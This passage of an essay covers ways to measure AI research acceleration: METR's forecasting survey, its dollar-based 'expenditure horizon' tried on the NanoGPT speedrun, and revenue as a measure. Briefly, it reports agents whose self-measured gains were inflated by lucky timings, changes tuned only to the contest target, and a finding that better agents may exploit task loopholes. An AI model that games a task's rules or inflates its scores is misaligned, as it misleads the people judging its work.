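A year earlier, METR had defined a speed-up differently. For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events, whether AI progress would become three times as fast. The exact question was whether, before 2029, there would be a two-year period in which effective compute grew by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

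METR calculates how much effective compute grew between two models by considering how much more compute a team would have needed to match the later model using algorithms from the earlier model's time, with about three months to adapt those algorithms.

This definition requires a way to tell when two models perform equally well. Since the loss on predicting text misses improvements from later stages of training, METR instead imagined a panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other tests to judge the models' relative economic value. The panel only has to judge when a scaled-up old model would be worth as much as the new one, not how much more either is worth than a third model. The amount of compute needed to scale up the old model then gives the size of the improvement.

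The question still depends on measuring growth in factors. Suppose effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, or a millionfold over the six years. Progress three times as fast would mean another millionfold increase in two years. If METR had asked about the absolute increase instead, the old pace would easily have been fast enough, because two more years at that pace would add 99 times the 2024 level, while the previous six years added slightly less than that level.

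The specialists gave a threefold acceleration a median probability of 20%, and the superforecasters gave it 8%. When they assumed that AI would outperform human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, their medians were much closer, at 20.5% and 18%. Neither group thought it would mean much if AI beat people at RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, because many of them expected that by 2027.

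The specialists and superforecasters disagreed far more about impact. METR asked about extreme events such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID. The specialists' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when METR told them to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The specialists generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI would match people at nearly everything, while the superforecasters were split.

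The probabilities are weak evidence because there were only 18 participants, and some seem to have understood the question differently. The disagreement is more informative because it shows that people can accept the same definition of a threefold acceleration and still have completely different expectations of what it would do to the world. Effective compute alone is therefore a poor measure of impact.

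### The expenditure horizon

A company deciding whether to hire another researcher or run more agents needs to compare costs, which time horizons don't measure. If the length of tasks agents can finish triples each year, but the cost of running them on those tasks grows fivefold, agents are becoming more expensive relative to people. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure in dollars, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement on an optimization problem. Costs include wages, AI model use and compute for experiments.

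If agents run out of ideas sooner than people do, as in the apple-picking model, agents are the better purchase below the expenditure horizon and people are the better purchase above it. METR tried this measure on the NanoGPT speedrun.

#### What a 1% improvement costs

METR first had to estimate how much human work an improvement takes. It interviewed two contributors who held 25 of the contest's 82 records and asked about six of those records in detail. They had spent about 142 hours on improvements that totaled 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%.

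METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code and discussions behind the records and estimate the work involved. It estimated about 10 hours per 1%. Its estimates for the six records from the interviews were about 37% too low in total, so METR multiplied all of its estimates by 1.58. This gave 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

The estimate is rough. One contributor spent 40 hours, mostly reading and experimenting, on a small code change that the AI estimated would take about 7 hours. With only six records, the correction factor could be from 1.07 to 2.62, which alone would put the cost of 1% between about $1,600 and $3,900. METR also left out around 500 hours that one of the contributors reported spending over the year thinking and chatting about the contest. Divided among that person's 18 records, this is about 28 hours each, more than the average of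 24 hours that METR counted for the six records.

The cost per 1% showed no clear trend as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. Each doubling of speed multiplies the work needed for the next 1% by 2^β, where β is the difficulty exponent, so a steady cost means that β is about 0. By this measure, ideas for the speedrun weren't getting harder to find.

METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and a single doubling is a narrow range. If the required effort had risen by 20%, β would be 0.26, and if it had risen by 50%, β would be 0.58. Assuming that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, the returns to research would be 3.8 and 1.7 respectively, instead of infinite. The effort estimates are rough enough that they could easily miss such a rise.

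The interviews also suggest that two opposing trends kept the cost steady. The contributors said that their tools and intuition improved with experience, while the remaining ideas became harder to find. If they became more productive per hour but each 1% still took the same number of hours, then the problem did get harder. Before January 2025, each 1% cost only about $200, mostly because contributors were importing ideas that others had already developed.

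#### What the agents found

METR gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 and five days to improve a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. The agents could run experiments on 32 chips at once, and in most runs these experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost. METR thinks a more economical setup would have made the improvements much cheaper, but probably not much larger.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had expenditure horizons of zero. The other four models ranged from $600 to $3,300, with Opus 4.8 at the top and GPT-5.5 next at $2,300. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, roughly what one or two human contributions achieve. METR estimates that people had put about $250,000 of labor into the contest by April. The starting code also included some improvements that AI had already found, which probably left fewer for the agents to find.

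The agents' own measurements had looked better than this. Timings vary a little from run to run, and an agent that keeps the best of many measurements tends to keep the lucky ones. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the code. If none of them had changed the speed, and random variation had a standard deviation of 0.3%, the best would still have appeared about 0.9% faster. METR therefore ran the promising solutions at least 40 more times each.

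The contest's maintainer then reviewed the changes that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made. About 70% of the ideas were good enough to accept, but they accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Counting only those ideas, the speed-ups shrink to around 0.9% and 0.5%. The maintainer rejected changes that worked only at the contest's exact target, and described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models. One exception was GPT-5.5's redesign of how data reaches the chips, which the maintainer called the "coolest one".

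#### How much the answer depends on human costs

METR repeated the calculation with other assumptions about what people would charge for a 1% improvement. The last column below shows Opus 4.8's horizon divided by that cost, which is the size of improvement at which the agent and the person are equal.

| Human cost of 1% | Horizon of GPT-5.5 | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Improvement at that point (Opus 4.8) |
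|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 | 0.12% |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 | 1.3% |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 | 1.4% |

A tenfold increase in the human cost lengthens the horizon of Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120. If human work is cheap, people overtake the agent before it has found anything substantial, and GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead. The improvement hardly changes between the last two rows, but the horizon more than quadruples because the agent replaces more expensive work. The $14,400 figure is more than METR spent on any run. METR accepts that the horizon is fairly sensitive to this assumption but argues that some measure is still useful. The order of the models is mostly stable, but a horizon of $3,300 on one problem and $6,600 on another wouldn't mean that the agent is twice as useful on the second.

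The measure also works badly when progress comes in large jumps. METR chose the speedrun partly because progress had become regular, and no contribution since January 2025 had exceeded 8%. In October, Brunborg's record cut the time by 83%. That equals about 176 successive improvements of 1%, which would cost around $440,000 at METR's rate. This is more than METR's estimate for all the labor in the contest's first two years, and the record very probably took far less work.

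Newer models may also have made the July results out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* called the early results underwhelming but noted that the latest generation could change that. METR (2026) used a constrained version of the contest, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. In observations from September 23, published in November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, largely because of its strong performance on that test. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

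The kind of contribution agents make also seems to be changing. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* found that, in a similar image recognition contest, Fable introduced new ideas, whereas Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule. Better agents may also be better at specification gaming, which means exploiting loopholes in a task's rules, and so at inflating the score.

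### Savings, scores and costs

The expenditure horizon differs from the amount of money an agent saves. Suppose a person makes a program 1% faster for every $2,500 spent, while an agent's improvements grow with the square root of the money spent on the agent.

| Spent on the agent | Improvement | Human cost of the same improvement | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.2% | $500 | $400 |
| $625 | 0.5% | $1,250 | $625 |
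| $2,500 | 1% | $2,500 | $0 |
| $10,000 | 2% | $5,000 | −$5,000 |

The expenditure horizon is $2,500, but a buyer who spends that much on the agent saves nothing compared with hiring only people. The best plan is to spend $625 on the agent and then switch to people, because beyond that point another dollar buys more improvement from a person. This plan saves the buyer $625, which is what the agent is worth to them. METR agrees that this maximum saving reflects economic value somewhat better than the horizon does, but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

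METR has also compiled a taxonomy of ways to measure agents when their results depend on spending. Five of these methods illustrate the main trade-offs.

| Measure | Does relabeling the score change it? | If agents beat people at every budget |
|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed budget | Yes | Still works |
| Cost of reaching a fixed score | No | Still works |
| Expenditure horizon | No | Has no finite value |
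| Maximum saving | No | Can grow without limit |
| Human cost divided by agent cost at a fixed score | No | Still works if people can reach the score |

Most published evaluations report the score at a fixed budget. This is reasonable if extra spending soon stops helping, but otherwise the result depends on the budget. In the example above, the agent beats the person at a budget of $100 and loses at $10,000. Reporting a score also brings back all the problems with the size of a benchmark point.

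The other four measures compare costs at equal scores, so they don't depend on how far apart the scores are. Each still needs a suitable target or a human comparison. The cost of reaching a fixed score is a good measure of how quickly a given ability becomes cheaper, but it can't describe progress to a score that no earlier model could reach at any price. Much of the improvement in recent models seems to be this kind of progress.

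Measures that compare agents with people have a different weakness. Suppose an agent can achieve any result for a tenth of what a person would charge. The two costs are never equal, so there is no expenditure horizon. Every dollar spent on the agent saves nine, so the total saving grows with the budget. The cost ratio is still 10, and would rise to 20 if the agent's cost halved. Once people can't achieve the result at all, even the ratio is undefined, just as the progress multiplier becomes infinite.

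All these measures treat the agent and the person as alternatives, although researchers mostly work with agents. METR suggests estimating a third curve for people with AI assistance, which could lie above both of the others. Its November experiment with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 is a step toward this, but it counted only human hours as an input.

### What a result is worth

People may value a result at far more or less than it cost to produce. The most direct way to measure its impact is to find out what they would pay for it. In his critique of capability scales, Gregory Lewis rejects benchmark scores, indices and time horizons, and concludes that money is the least bad measure.

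Lewis argues that measuring progress in money avoids the question of what capability is. The price someone will pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. It is hard to say whether anyone should care about an ECI of 300, but it is obvious why a doubling of unemployment matters. Most predictions that AI will transform the world also include drastic economic effects, so economic data should eventually show whether they are right.

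Money largely meets the test of equal value, at least for a single buyer. The thousandth dollar saved is worth about as much as the tenth, unless the sums are large enough to change how rich the buyer is. Money also has no maximum. But the values of separate results can't simply be added together if the results overlap, as with the two tricks that each halve a training bill.

Revenue is the easiest measure to observe. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. The apparent acceleration at least partly reflects Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

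Combined revenue can grow at an accelerating rate without any company speeding up, because the faster-growing company earns an increasing share of the total. Suppose one company starts with revenue of $9 billion and triples it every year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold each year. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. The crucial question for Todd is therefore whether Anthropic can keep up its pace once it earns most of the revenue.

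Revenue also depends on competition. If a model saves its users $100 an hour and nobody else offers anything similar, its developer might charge $80. If a rival releases an equally good model for free and the price falls to $5, revenue from the same use falls by 94%, although users get the same benefit. Todd expects prices to understate value because open-source models compete fiercely with paid ones. Revenue can also overstate value if companies subsidize their customers or investors' money circulates among AI companies as sales.

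Prices can also exaggerate differences in quality. Lewis points out that the best footballers can earn many times as much as an average professional without running ten times as fast, because a small advantage decides who wins. If customers all want the best model, a developer that is slightly ahead may take most of the market, and its revenue would then measure its rank more than the size of its lead.

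Timing is a bigger problem when measuring the pace of research. Lewis believes that coding agents have transformed software engineering, yet time horizons showed no unusual jump when this happened. Earlier models may already have been good enough, with products and working habits taking longer to catch up. In that case, this year's revenue partly reflects earlier research, and today's research will show up in revenue later. Lewis also suggests that engineers may have taken some of the early benefit as more pleasant work, which doesn't appear in a company's accounts.

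Inside a laboratory, the savings from a cheaper training method are easier to calculate and appear sooner, but they depend on how much the laboratory spends. A 1% saving is worth ten times as much on a $1 billion run as on a $100 million run. If researchers find one such method every month while the training budget grows tenfold, the dollar value of each month's work grows tenfold too, even though they aren't finding methods any faster. Valuing every method at the same budget removes this effect and makes the dollar measure equivalent to counting percentage savings.

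New capabilities have no earlier cost to compare with, so someone has to judge what they are worth. METR's taxonomy defines the value of an agent as the payment that would leave someone just as well off as using it. One could apply the same idea to research results by asking managers how much of the year's compute they would give up to keep each one. If they would give up 2% for one result and 4% for another, but only 5% for both, their answers would show that the two results overlap.

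Lewis notes that in such judgments people can often compare gaps as well as levels. Almost everyone would agree that the United States is less democratic than Iceland and more democratic than North Korea, and that the gap with North Korea is larger. Experts who can tell when two gaps are equal can build an interval scale.

The experts' estimates may be wrong. Managers have an incentive to exaggerate the value of their teams' work, and informed people in METR's forecasting pilot imagined very different consequences of the same progress. A laboratory could record its estimates when it makes a discovery and compare them a few years later with what the discovery saved or earned. This would come too late to measure the current pace of research, but it would show whose estimates to trust in future.
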